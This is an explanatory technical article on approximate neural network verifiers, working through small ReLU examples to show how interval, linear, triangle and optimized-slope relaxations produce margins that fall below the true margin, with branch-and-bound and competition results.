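# Approximate neural network verifiers: how their output margin relates to the true distance from a property violation

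## The verification problem and three ways to measure distance to a violation

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as specified on every input in a given set, or finding an input on which it does not. Testing cannot prove that the network always behaves as specified, because it covers only the inputs that someone tries. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes a small network with two inputs and three hidden neurons that seems to output roughly the larger input: 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). For (100, 0), however, the same network outputs 107.9.

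Exact verification is slow, so most tools rely at least partly on approximate verifiers. These compute a set containing every output the network could produce and report the worst value in that set. A positive value proves that the property holds, but a negative value alone doesn't show whether it is violated. Some recent search methods nevertheless treat a very negative value as a sign that a violation is near. Whether this is justified depends on how the reported value relates to the network's true distance from a violation, which can be defined in several ways.

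### Networks, regions and properties

A feed-forward network N passes a vector through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry of the result. The usual function in this field is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer normally omits the ReLU. Because ReLU is piecewise linear, the whole network is too. Its input space divides into flat-sided cells, and within each cell the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

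A verification problem adds an input region X and a property. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) write the property as f(N(x)) > 0, where the property function f maps the network's output to a single number. This form can also express combinations of linear conditions. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) show that conditions joined by "and" reduce to the minimum of their values, and those joined by "or" to the maximum. For instance, "the output y lies between 2 and 5" becomes min(y − 2, 5 − y) > 0.

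The standard case is the local robustness of an image classifier, a network that gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest. For an image x₀ that the network labels correctly, the region X contains all images whose pixel values each differ from those in x₀ by at most some small ε. The property requires the label to stay the same throughout X. Here f is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. If a picture of a cat scores 7.1 for "cat", 5.0 for "dog" and 2.3 for "ship", then f is 2.1. The regions are tiny. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) uses ε = 2/255 and ε = 8/255 for small color photographs, so each color value can change by at most 2 or 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

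A counterexample is an input in X for which f(N(x)) is zero or less. In principle, checking one only requires confirming that it lies in X, running the network and looking at the sign of f(N(x)). Rounding errors can make that sign unreliable when the value is close to zero. The 2026 competition therefore required the input to lie exactly in the region, and put counterexamples that break the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 in a separate class. Those earned full points but could not overturn another tool's proof.

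### Three meanings of distance

The pointwise margin is the value of f at one input. It takes one run of the network to compute and describes only that input.

The true margin, m*, is the smallest pointwise margin in X. The property holds on the whole region if m* is positive; otherwise, a counterexample exists. Bunel and colleagues describe a positive minimum as "the margin by which the property is satisfied".

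The input distance is the size of the smallest change to a given input that violates the property. It is measured in the units of the input, such as pixel values, whereas both margins are in units of the network's output. The input distance is also called the "robust radius" or "minimum adversarial distortion" in the literature on attacks.

Bunel and colleagues supply a toy network small enough to work through by hand. It has inputs x₁ and x₂, two hidden neurons, and the output

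y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂),

which is just −|x₁ + x₂|. Both inputs range from −2 to 2, and the property is y > −5, so f is y + 5. At the origin the pointwise margin is 5. The worst inputs in the region are (2, 2) and (−2, −2), where y is −4, so the true margin is 1. To break the property starting from the origin, both inputs have to reach 2.5 or both −2.5, which makes the input distance 2.5 if one measures a change by its largest coordinate. Small alterations to the problem move the three numbers separately:

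| Problem | Pointwise margin at the center | True margin m* | Input distance from the center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center (0, 0), inputs move by up to 2 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Center (0, 0), inputs move by up to 3 | 5 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Center (1, 1), inputs move by up to 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Center (0, 0), up to 2, f multiplied by 10 | 50 | 10 | 2.5 |

Enlarging the region changes only the true margin, which reaches zero when the inputs may move by exactly 2.5. In general, for a region centered on x₀, the property holds precisely when the radius is smaller than the input distance. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) use this to build test problems in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*. They compute the exact input distance of a small network and then set ε just below it, so that the property barely holds. However, the size of the true margin does not determine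 the input distance. Multiplying f by 10 makes both margins ten times larger but leaves the input distance unchanged.

On real classifiers, the pointwise margin can still correlate with the input distance. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, compared the two across 10,000 test images for a range of classifiers trained to resist attacks. They found correlations of up to 0.86 for most models and clearly weaker ones for two. They estimated the input distances with an attack that searches for the nearest input with a different predicted label, because the exact distance is infeasible to compute for deep networks.

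### Why exact answers are slow

A ReLU whose input keeps one sign over the whole region is linear there, because it either outputs zero or passes its input through. Verification is hard because of unstable ReLUs, whose input can be positive or negative on the region (Lu and Kumar (2019) call them "ambiguous" in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*). If there are k of them, their signs can combine in up to 2ᵏ ways, each with its own linear problem. An exact solver can encode each choice as a 0–1 variable and rule out many combinations at once, but in bad cases it must still check a very large number. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, report that Reluplex, an early exact verifier, can need several hours to find the input distance of one example on a network with just 300 neurons.

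Better engineering has helped a great deal since then, but the problem is also formally hard. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) identifies flaws in the earlier proofs of this result but reports no reason to doubt the result itself. One of the constructions allowed real-valued solutions that corresponded to no solution of the logic problem it was meant to encode. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem stays NP-complete for ReLU networks only four neurons wide, so depth alone is enough to make it hard.

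### What an approximate verifier reports

An approximate verifier avoids the combinations. It builds an over-approximation, a set Ω that contains every output the network can produce on X and usually others besides. To do so it applies a relaxation to each unstable ReLU, replacing the function with simpler bounds that enclose it. The verifier margin, p̂, is the smallest value of f over Ω. Zhang and colleagues call it the "verifier assessment". Since Ω contains all the real outputs, a minimum over Ω can never exceed the minimum over the real outputs alone, so

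p̂ ≤ m*.

The slack is the difference m* − p̂, which is at least zero. It is usually unknown, because knowing it would also give m* and make the verifier unnecessary.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, shows where slack comes from. In the toy problem, each hidden neuron receives an input between −4 and 4 and so outputs something between 0 and 4. Interval arithmetic tracks these ranges separately, so it allows both neurons to output 4 at once, which would require x₁ + x₂ to equal both 4 and −4. This impossible combination puts y at −8 and p̂ at −3, although m* is 1, and it accounts for the entire slack of 4. For the smaller region around (1, 1), neither ReLU is unstable and interval arithmetic returns exactly 1, so two problems with the same true margin have verifier margins of −3 and 1.

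Troxell and colleagues use the same effect as a stress test. They pair neurons in expressions such as ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(s), which can never be negative because ReLU never decreases. With s between −1 and 1, the first term ranges from 0 to 1.5 and the second from 0 to 1, so a verifier that treats them independently can return a lower bound of −1 when the true minimum is 0. Averaging over many such pairs does not reduce the error, and the property still holds by construction.

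When p̂ is zero or less, the verifier typically also returns an input x̂ as a proposed counterexample. The counterexample is spurious if the real network satisfies the property at x̂. In the toy problem, every proposed counterexample is spurious because no input in the region violates the property.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, define a verifier as sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and as complete if it produces one or the other for any network in finite time. An approximate verifier is sound if we treat a negative p̂ as "undecided" and x̂ as a possible counterexample to check. It is incomplete because it always returns "undecided" for some true properties, but it is fast. Once the ranges of the hidden neurons are known, one of the bounds that Bunel and colleagues use takes about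 as much computation as a single backward pass through the network.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound recovers completeness by running the approximate verifier repeatedly on smaller problems. It first runs the verifier on the whole region, and if p̂ is positive, the property holds. Otherwise, it runs the real network on x̂ and stops if x̂ violates the property. If x̂ is spurious, the method picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem by the sign of that neuron's input. The ReLU outputs zero in one subproblem and passes its input through in the other, so neither subproblem needs to relax it. The method repeats these steps on the subproblems until every open one has a positive p̂ or one of them yields a real counterexample.

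A single split solves the toy problem. Where x₁ + x₂ is at least zero, the second neuron outputs zero, so y cannot fall below −4 and p̂ rises to 1. The other half is symmetric. This requires the verifier to apply the new sign constraint to both neurons. Plain interval arithmetic does not, and would still give a p̂ of −3 for one of the halves.

The loop always ends if the verifier takes full account of the constraints, because there are finitely many ReLUs and a subproblem with every sign fixed is linear. But the number of subproblems can double at each level, and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes the resulting search tree as exponential in size. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in the 2026 competition all combined fast linear bounds with branch and bound. The winner, α,β-CROWN, still failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 robustness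 tasks within 1,000 seconds each, on classifiers trained with certification in mind.

With so many subproblems, the order in which a tool visits them matters. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small network whose output O should satisfy O + 2.5 > 0. The verifier returns −2.7 for the whole problem, with a spurious counterexample. Splitting the problem gives subproblems with values of −2.52 and −2.65, both with spurious counterexamples. Splitting again gives 0.23 and 0.24, which prove the property for those subproblems, −0.75, which leaves it undecided, and −2, which comes with a real counterexample. The network therefore violates the property, and the value for the real counterexample is less negative than the three values for spurious ones.

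ABONN, the method that Fukuda and colleagues propose, would have explored the −2.65 branch before the −2.52 branch because it treats a lower value as a sign that a counterexample is more likely. They acknowledge that p̂ is imprecise but say that, for a fixed verifier, it is "correlated with the real satisfaction level", here called m*. The true margins are in the same order as these two values unless the slack on the −2.65 branch exceeds the slack on the other by 0.13 or more. The verifier doesn't report either slack, so the two values alone don't show which branch has the lower true margin.

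## How an approximate verifier computes its margin

The verifier margin depends on the verifier as well as on the network. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, treat the verifier that supplies p̂ as a replaceable part of branch and bound, which could be DeepPoly, Planet or some other tool. These tools enclose the network's outputs in different ways, so they can report different margins for the same problem. One small function is enough to show this:

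f(x) = 1 − 1.1·ReLU(x) + 10·ReLU(x + ½) − 10·ReLU(x + ½) + 4·ReLU(x − ½) − 4·ReLU(x − ½), with x between −1 and 1.

This network has one input, five hidden neurons and the output f. The last four terms cancel, so f(x) = 1 − 1.1·ReLU(x). It equals 1 for every negative x and falls steadily from x = 0 to −0.1 at x = 1. The true margin is therefore −0.1, and the counterexamples are the inputs from 10/11 (about 0.91) upward.

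The verifiers below treat the repeated terms as separate neurons. The example is artificial because a trained network is unlikely to contain exact copies of a neuron with opposite weights, and a simple preprocessing step could merge them. After merging, interval bounds, one-line relaxations and the triangle program would all return exactly −0.1. So the example isolates one cause of error, which is that the verifier ignores how two neurons' outputs change together.

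### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation takes the network and a range for each input, and returns a range for every neuron and for the output. The lower end of the range for f is p̂. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each range by its center μ and its radius r, which is half its width. A layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

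μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. ReLU never decreases, so it simply turns the range [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

In the example, x has center 0 and radius 1. The input of ReLU(x) therefore lies in [−1, 1], that of ReLU(x + ½) in [−0.5, 1.5] and that of ReLU(x − ½) in [−1.5, 0.5]. These ranges are exact. After the ReLU they become [0, 1], [0, 1.5] and [0, 0.5]. The lowest value of f that they allow is

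1 − 1.1·1 + 10·0 − 10·1.5 + 4·0 − 4·0.5 = −17.1.

The error enters through the radius. In the center of f, the weights +10 and −10 cancel, as do +4 and −4, which leaves 0.45, but the radius uses their absolute values, so it grows to 0.55 + 7.5 + 7.5 + 1 + 1 = 17.55. Subtracting the radius from the center gives −17.1 again. Changing the weights ±10 to ±20 would leave f unchanged but lower p̂ to −32.1.

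Intervals are attractive because they need little computation, which Gowal and colleagues put at about two forward passes through the network. They also found a way to tighten the bound on the difference between two class scores without extra computation. The last layer and the difference are both linear, so one can merge them into a single set of weights and bound the difference directly. Anything the two scores have in common then cancels before the verifier takes absolute values, which doesn't happen if one computes a range for each score and subtracts the highest value of one from the lowest value of the other. In the running example, f is already the output, so there is nothing to merge.

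### One-line relaxations: DeepPoly and CROWN

Intervals record how large a neuron's output can be but not how it depends on the input. Linear relaxations keep some of that dependence. Suppose that a ReLU receives an input z known to lie in [l, u], and call its output y. If z keeps one sign, the ReLU is linear and needs no relaxation. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable and the verifier uses the bounds

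az ≤ y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where the slope a can be any number between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph bends upward at zero, so it never rises above this line. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope from 0 to 1, because such a line lies at or below z for positive z and at or below 0 for negative z.

Two methods built on these bounds, CROWN and DeepPoly, appeared within a few months of each other. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. Both use one upper and one lower line per neuron and choose the lower slope a that leaves the smallest area between the two lines. The area is ½u(u − l) for a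 = 0 and ½(−l)(u − l) for a = 1, and it changes linearly in between, so one of these two slopes always gives the smallest area. Both methods therefore take a = 1 if u > −l and a = 0 if u < −l. When u = −l, DeepPoly takes 0 and CROWN takes 1.

To get a margin, the verifier works backward from f. It starts with f as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs and replaces each unstable ReLU by one of its lines. Where the weight is positive, f is smallest when the neuron's output is small, so the verifier uses the lower line. Where the weight is negative, it uses the upper line. The result is a linear expression in the inputs of that layer's ReLUs, which the layer's weights turn into an expression in the outputs of the layer before. Repeating this leads back to the network's input, with a bound of the form f(x) ≥ A·x + c. If each coordinate of x can move by up to ε from a center x₀, the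 smallest value of the right-hand side is

p̂ = A·x₀ + c − ε(|A₁| + |A₂| + …).

The running example has a single hidden layer, so one round is enough:

| Term of f | Range [l, u] | Line used | Lower bound on the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.1·ReLU(x) | [−1, 1] | upper, 0.5(x + 1) | −0.55x − 0.55 |
| +10·ReLU(x + ½) | [−0.5, 1.5] | lower, slope 1 | 10x + 5 |
| −10·ReLU(x + ½) | [−0.5, 1.5] | upper, 0.75(x + 1) | −7.5x − 7.5 |
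| +4·ReLU(x − ½) | [−1.5, 0.5] | lower, slope 0 | 0 |
| −4·ReLU(x − ½) | [−1.5, 0.5] | upper, 0.25(x + 1) | −x − 1 |

Together with the constant 1, the bounds add up to f(x) ≥ 0.95x − 3.05. This lower bound is smallest at x = −1, which gives p̂ = −4.0. DeepPoly and CROWN agree here because ReLU(x), although a tie, has a negative weight, so its lower line isn't used. Most of the improvement over −17.1 comes from the second and third rows, which are now both expressions in x, so 10x and −7.5x partly cancel. The proposed counterexample is also x = −1, but it is spurious because f(−1) = 1.

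Choosing the smallest area doesn't always give the best bound. For ReLU(x + ½) on its own, the rule selects slope 1, which gives a lower bound of −0.5, while interval arithmetic gives the exact bound of 0.

Singh and colleagues work through a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, where the property is that the first output exceeds the second. One second-layer neuron has a true maximum of 2 before its ReLU. The verifier computes an upper bound of 3 if it works back to the input, and 4 if it stops at the first layer and inserts the ranges of that layer's outputs. For the network's two outputs it computes the ranges [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], which only show that the first minus the second is at least −1. Bounding this difference directly gives 1, the exact minimum, because both outputs contain the same hidden neuron with the same weight, so it cancels. In the running example, the copies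 are separate neurons, and the verifier replaces them with different lines before they can cancel.

Singh and colleagues explain that the verifier keeps only one of the two lower bounds, y ≥ 0 or y ≥ z, because keeping both would make the number of expressions grow exponentially. An expression with p positively weighted neurons would have 2ᵖ possible lower bounds after one layer.

The method needs l and u for every hidden neuron before it can draw any lines. It finds them by treating each neuron in turn as the output, starting from the first layer. This step takes most of the time. For a network with m layers of n neurons, bounding one neuron takes on the order of mn² operations, and bounding all of them takes on the order of m²n³. Zhang, Weng and colleagues report that CROWN handles a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. CROWN also works for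 smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, given two lines that enclose the curve between l and u, but this takes about 20% more computation.

### Parallel lines and zonotopes

Some methods restrict the choice further by giving the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). Fast-Lin, a predecessor of CROWN, does this, and so does DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) present in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. Salman and colleagues point out that the resulting shape is a zonotope, the set of points one can reach from a center by adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. Linear layers map zonotopes to zonotopes exactly, so a verifier can pass one through the network and add a new vector for each unstable ReLU.

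In the example, parallel lines give the positively weighted copies slopes of 0.75 and 0.25. The bound becomes f(x) ≥ −0.55x − 4.8, whose minimum of −5.35 is looser than DeepPoly's −4.0. However, this minimum is at x = 1, where f is −0.1, so the looser relaxation happens to yield a genuine counterexample, while DeepPoly yields a spurious one.

On larger networks, with four and seven layers of 1,024 neurons each, being free to choose the lower slope let Zhang, Weng and colleagues certify input changes 19 to 26% larger than with Fast-Lin. This took roughly twice as long.

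### The triangle linear program

A linear program minimizes a linear function subject to linear constraints, and solvers can handle several constraints per neuron without writing out every combination. That makes it possible to keep both lower bounds. For an unstable ReLU the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

which enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Salman and colleagues trace this relaxation to Ehlers, who published it in 2017 and built the verifier Planet. They show that it is the tightest convex relaxation of a ReLU taken on its own. With the same l and u, it therefore never gives a lower margin than intervals or one-line relaxations do.

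The program takes the network, the input region, the property, and l and u for every hidden neuron. It has a variable for each network input, each neuron's input, and each neuron's output. The solver returns p̂ and values for all the variables, including the input x̂ at which the minimum occurs.

To work out the example by hand, one can ask which outputs the solver would choose for a given x. It sets each positively weighted neuron as low as it can, to the true ReLU value, and each negatively weighted neuron as high as it can, on the upper line. All three upper lines are multiples of x + 1, and with their weights they sum to −(0.55 + 7.5 + 1)(x + 1). What remains to minimize is

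g(x) = 1 − 9.05(x + 1) + 10·ReLU(x + ½) + 4·ReLU(x − ½).

The slope of g is −9.05 from x = −1 to −½, 0.95 from −½ to ½, and 4.95 after that. The minimum is therefore at x = −½, where g is 1 − 9.05·0.5 = −3.525.

So the program returns −3.525 and proposes x = −0.5 as a counterexample. The counterexample is spurious, because the real network outputs f(−0.5) = 1, its highest value. All five neurons should output 0 at this input. The solver sets the positively weighted copies to 0, but it sets the negatively weighted ones to 0.375 and 0.125, which lowers the output by 10·0.375 = 3.75 and 4·0.125 = 0.5. It also sets ReLU(x) to 0.25, which lowers the output by another 0.275. These three errors add up to 4.525, the whole difference between f and g at that point.

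At x = 1, by contrast, every upper line touches its ReLU, so g equals the true value, −0.1. The relaxation is exact where the violation is but loose in the middle of the region, so its minimum is in the middle. The nearest real counterexample is 1.4 away from the proposed one, in an interval of length 2.

Solving one such linear program for the output is feasible for moderately sized networks. The tightest version of the method also computes every l and u this way, which takes two linear programs per hidden neuron. Salman and colleagues did this for small image classifiers on a cluster of 1,000 nodes, and their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. The margins were still too low to certify many of the images on which attacks had failed. A common compromise is to compute the hidden ranges with a one-line method and solve a linear program only for the output.

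### Optimized slopes: α-CROWN

The area rule looks at one neuron at a time and ignores what the rest of the network does with its output. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, instead treat the lower slopes as adjustable numbers, collected in a vector α, and search for the values that give the highest margin:

p̂ = max over α of [min over x of L(x, α)], with every slope between 0 and 1.

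Here L(x, α) is the linear lower bound from CROWN's backward pass with slopes α. The inner minimum has the closed form given above. For the outer maximum, the method computes how p̂ changes with each slope, adjusts the slopes slightly to raise p̂, and moves any slope that has left the interval from 0 to 1 back into it. Every choice of slopes is sound, so the search can stop at any time and still return a valid margin.

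Only two slopes matter in the example: a for the positively weighted copy of ReLU(x + ½), and b for that of ReLU(x − ½). The bound is

f(x) ≥ (10a + 4b − 9.05)x + 5a − 2b − 8.05.

The area rule sets a = 1 and b = 0, which gives a margin p̂ of −4.0. Near this point p̂ equals 1 − 5a − 6b, so lowering a raises the margin, while b is already at its minimum. With a step size of 0.01, the first step lowers a to 0.95 and raises p̂ to −3.75. The second lowers a to 0.90 and raises p̂ to −3.6, slightly overshooting the best value, a = 0.905. There the coefficient of x is zero and p̂ is −3.525, the same as for the triangle program. Setting both a and b to 0 would give −17.1, the same as for intervals.

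The agreement with the triangle program is no coincidence. Salman and colleagues showed that choosing the slopes amounts to solving the dual of that linear program, a second optimization problem with the same optimal value. If l and u are fixed, the best slopes therefore give exactly the triangle margin. (At that point the bound in the example is flat, so unlike the linear program it doesn't single out an input to test.)

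In deeper networks, α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than a triangle program. The ranges of later neurons depend on the slopes in earlier layers, so adjusting those slopes can narrow l and u and shrink the triangles. A linear program can't adjust the ranges this way, because the constraint y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) would no longer be linear if l and u were variables. Xu and colleagues show a case in which the optimized bound soon becomes tighter than that of a linear program built from the initial ranges. A new linear program built from the improved ranges was then slightly tighter again. Gradient steps may also stop short of the best slopes, so neither method is always tighter.

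Speed is the larger advantage. A gradient step uses the same matrix operations as training, which graphics processors do well, and Xu and colleagues report that computing a bound this way is one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program. They compared their verifier with that of Bunel and colleagues, which uses linear programs and the same basic rule for choosing which neuron to split. On the easiest set of problems, where both solved everything, the average time fell from 522.5 to 11.9 seconds, even though the new verifier processed more than four times as many subproblems (2,589 against 585 on average). Part of the gain comes from bounding hundreds of subproblems at once, which the faster method makes practical.

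### Relaxing several neurons together

All the methods so far relax each ReLU separately, given its range. Salman and colleagues identify this as one source of the remaining error, because the neurons' separate ranges don't show which values can occur together. Multi-neuron relaxations add constraints that involve two or more neurons. In the running example, these constraints could require the two copies of ReLU(x + ½) to have equal outputs, and likewise the two copies of ReLU(x − ½). The repeated terms would then cancel inside the linear program, and p̂ would be −0.1.

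In a real network the useful constraints are less obvious, and there are many candidates. A layer with 1,000 unstable neurons has 499,500 pairs, so a tool has to choose which groups of neurons to consider. The resulting program takes the same inputs as the triangle program, plus this choice of groups. It also outputs a p̂, but it is larger and slower to solve.

Semidefinite relaxations take the products of neuron values into account. The equation y = ReLU(z) holds exactly when y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. The last condition contains products of variables, which a linear program can't express. A semidefinite program gives each product its own variable and arranges these in a square matrix X. It requires X to be positive semidefinite, a condition that every matrix of genuine products satisfies. Other matrices satisfy it too, so the result is still a relaxation.

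Chiu and Zhang (2023) explain in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* that the matrix has a row and a column for every input and every ReLU. A classifier for small images of handwritten digits with just 200 ReLUs needs a 986 × 986 matrix, close to the limit of current solvers, whose running time can grow with the sixth power of the matrix size. Their method replaces this matrix with one that has at most 10 columns. The search for the best narrow matrix could get stuck at a poor solution, so they take the certified margin from the dual problem, where any feasible values give a valid lower bound. On the models they tested, this bound was tighter than the one from the best linear program and took a similar time to compute.

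### What the leading verifiers use

The reports on the annual verification competition include each team's description of its tool. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven ranked tools, and the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues lists 13. The table covers every tool that finished in the top six in either year.

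| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | How it computes bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | One-line relaxations with optimized slopes, plus cutting planes |
| Vibecheck | – | 2 | A mixture that includes zonotopes, star sets and optimized slopes |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | Several kinds of zonotopes |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | Over-approximation inside a logic solver, with linear programs |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | Star sets, from loose to exact |
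| CORA | 4 | 6 | Zonotopes, in batches on a graphics processor |
| nnenum | 6 | 11 | Star sets at several levels of precision |

The winner in both years, α,β-CROWN, builds on the method of Xu and colleagues. The β part adds the sign constraints that come from splitting neurons. Cutting planes are extra linear constraints that remove part of the relaxation but none of the network's real behavior, and they can involve several neurons at once. On smaller networks the tool also passes the problem to an exact solver, which works faster when the hidden ranges are tight. None of the teams in the table mentions semidefinite relaxations.

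Star sets, which NNV and nnenum use, describe a region by linear constraints on shared variables. They can represent a ReLU's output exactly by splitting into two sets, or approximate it without splitting. NNV starts with a loose approximation. If the property is still undecided and time remains, it moves on to tighter approximations and finally to exact analysis.

Vibecheck is a new verifier that its team wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines most of the techniques its competitors use. Another entrant, SuperSimple, serves as a baseline. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN on the whole region, and stops without a result if p̂ is still not positive. It came ninth in 2026, ahead of four other tools.

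The inequality p̂ ≤ m* holds in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors can break it when the two values are very close. DeepPoly accounts for rounding in its bounds, and PyRAT does so when it runs on a CPU. The α,β-CROWN team states only that its tool runs in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point.

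## How far the computed margin falls below the true one

The verifier margin p̂ is the true margin m* minus the slack. In the five-neuron example, where m* is −0.1, the slack is 17.0 with interval bounds, 5.25 with parallel lines, 3.9 with DeepPoly and 3.425 with the triangle program. For a given relaxation, the slack depends on how many ReLUs are unstable, how wide their ranges are, how strongly later layers weight them, and how much of the dependence between neurons the verifier ignores.

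### The error from one ReLU

Suppose that an unstable ReLU receives an input z between l and u. The triangle's upper line lies above the ReLU by

u(z − l)/(u − l) when z ≤ 0, and −l(u − z)/(u − l) when z ≥ 0.

This gap grows as z rises to zero and shrinks afterward, so it is largest at z = 0, where it equals

−ul/(u − l).

The largest gap is 0.5 for the range [−1, 1] and 5 for [−10, 10]. A wide range can also have a small gap, such as [−0.01, 5], where the largest gap is slightly less than 0.01. The largest gap is always between 0.5 and 1 times the smaller of u and −l, so a ReLU that is barely unstable adds little error.

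Enlarging the input region widens these ranges. If a neuron's input range has center μ and radius r, then l = μ − r and u = μ + r. The ReLU is stable until r exceeds |μ|, after which its largest gap is (r² − μ²)/(2r). With μ = 1, the gap is 0 at r = 1, 0.75 at r = 2 and 1.875 at r = 4. In the first hidden layer, r is proportional to ε, so a larger ε makes more neurons unstable and increases the error from those already unstable.

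### How errors add up across a network

Later weights multiply each neuron's error. In the five-neuron example, the three negatively weighted neurons have largest gaps of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.375, and weights of size 1.1, 10 and 4. Multiplied together, these lower the bound by up to 0.55, 3.75 and 1.5, or 5.8 in total. The triangle program's slack is only 3.425, partly because the three gaps peak at different inputs.

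*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives the general formula for parallel lines. For each unstable neuron, if the coefficient linking its output to f is negative, the lower bound subtracts −ul/(u − l) times the coefficient's magnitude. The coefficient combines the later weights and ReLU slopes along every path to the output. For example, an error of 0.5 that passes through weights of magnitude 3 and 4, with an active stable ReLU between them, can lower the bound by 6.

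*Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ni and colleagues, 2020) describes the same calculation as an attack on a linear network. The attacker can change the input and shift each unstable neuron separately, within limits set by l and u. The bound is the linear network's output on the original input plus the worst total effect of these changes. In the real network, the input determines the hidden neurons' values, so an attacker cannot shift them separately.

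Depth adds error even when the weights don't amplify anything. A small network from Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, computes the larger of two inputs as

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, their maximum never exceeds 1, but the triangle relaxation allows an output of 1.5. For the property that the output stays below 1.2, m* is 0.2 and p̂ is −0.3. If further layers compare this maximum with a third input and then a fourth, the same calculation gives upper bounds of 1.9 and about 2.24, although the true maximum is still 1. The error grows even though every weight is 1 or −1, because a loose bound on one maximum widens the computed input range of the next ReLU. Salman and colleagues list this compounding among the main sources of looseness and warn that it could be especially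 a problem in very deep networks.

The triangle relaxation also loses part of the dependence between x₂ and the ReLU. When x₂ is 1, the ReLU must output 0, but the triangle allows 0.5 if x₁ is also 1. Adding the constraint that the ReLU's output is at most 1 − x₂ removes all the slack. A method that relaxes each ReLU separately can't include this constraint, because it also involves the neuron that carries x₂ forward.

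The slack also depends on the shape of the input region. Some robustness problems limit the Euclidean length (ℓ2 norm) of the change to the input instead of limiting each coordinate separately. Take the function −ReLU(x₁) − … − ReLU(xₙ) on the ball of radius 1 around the origin. Its true minimum is −√n, where all inputs equal 1/√n. A verifier that uses only the bounds −1 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 replaces the function with the linear lower bound −½(x₁ + … + xₙ) − n/2. Even if it then minimizes this bound over the ball, it gets −√n/2 − n/2. For n = 100 that is −55, while the true minimum is −10. On the box where each input ranges from −1 to 1, both values are −100 and the slack is zero.

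*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two inputs and shows that the constant term can be too large by a factor of √n. The smallest box around an n-dimensional ball has corners √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, √n is about 55. The method keeps the slopes of an ordinary one-line relaxation but computes a better constant term for the ball, using one extra parameter per layer.

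### Measurements

Because m* is usually unknown, researchers compare p̂ with an attack bound U, the lowest pointwise margin that an attack has found. Since U is never below m*, the slack is at most U − p̂. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that lowers f and returns it to the region whenever it leaves. A wide gap between U and p̂ can mean a loose verifier, a weak attack or both.

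A proposed counterexample x̂ also limits the slack, which is at most f(N(x̂)) − p̂. Zhu and colleagues use this difference as an indicator of looseness. In the five-neuron example, the difference for parallel lines is 5.25, which equals the true slack because the proposed counterexample is the worst input. For the triangle program, the difference is 4.525, which is 1.1 more than the true slack.

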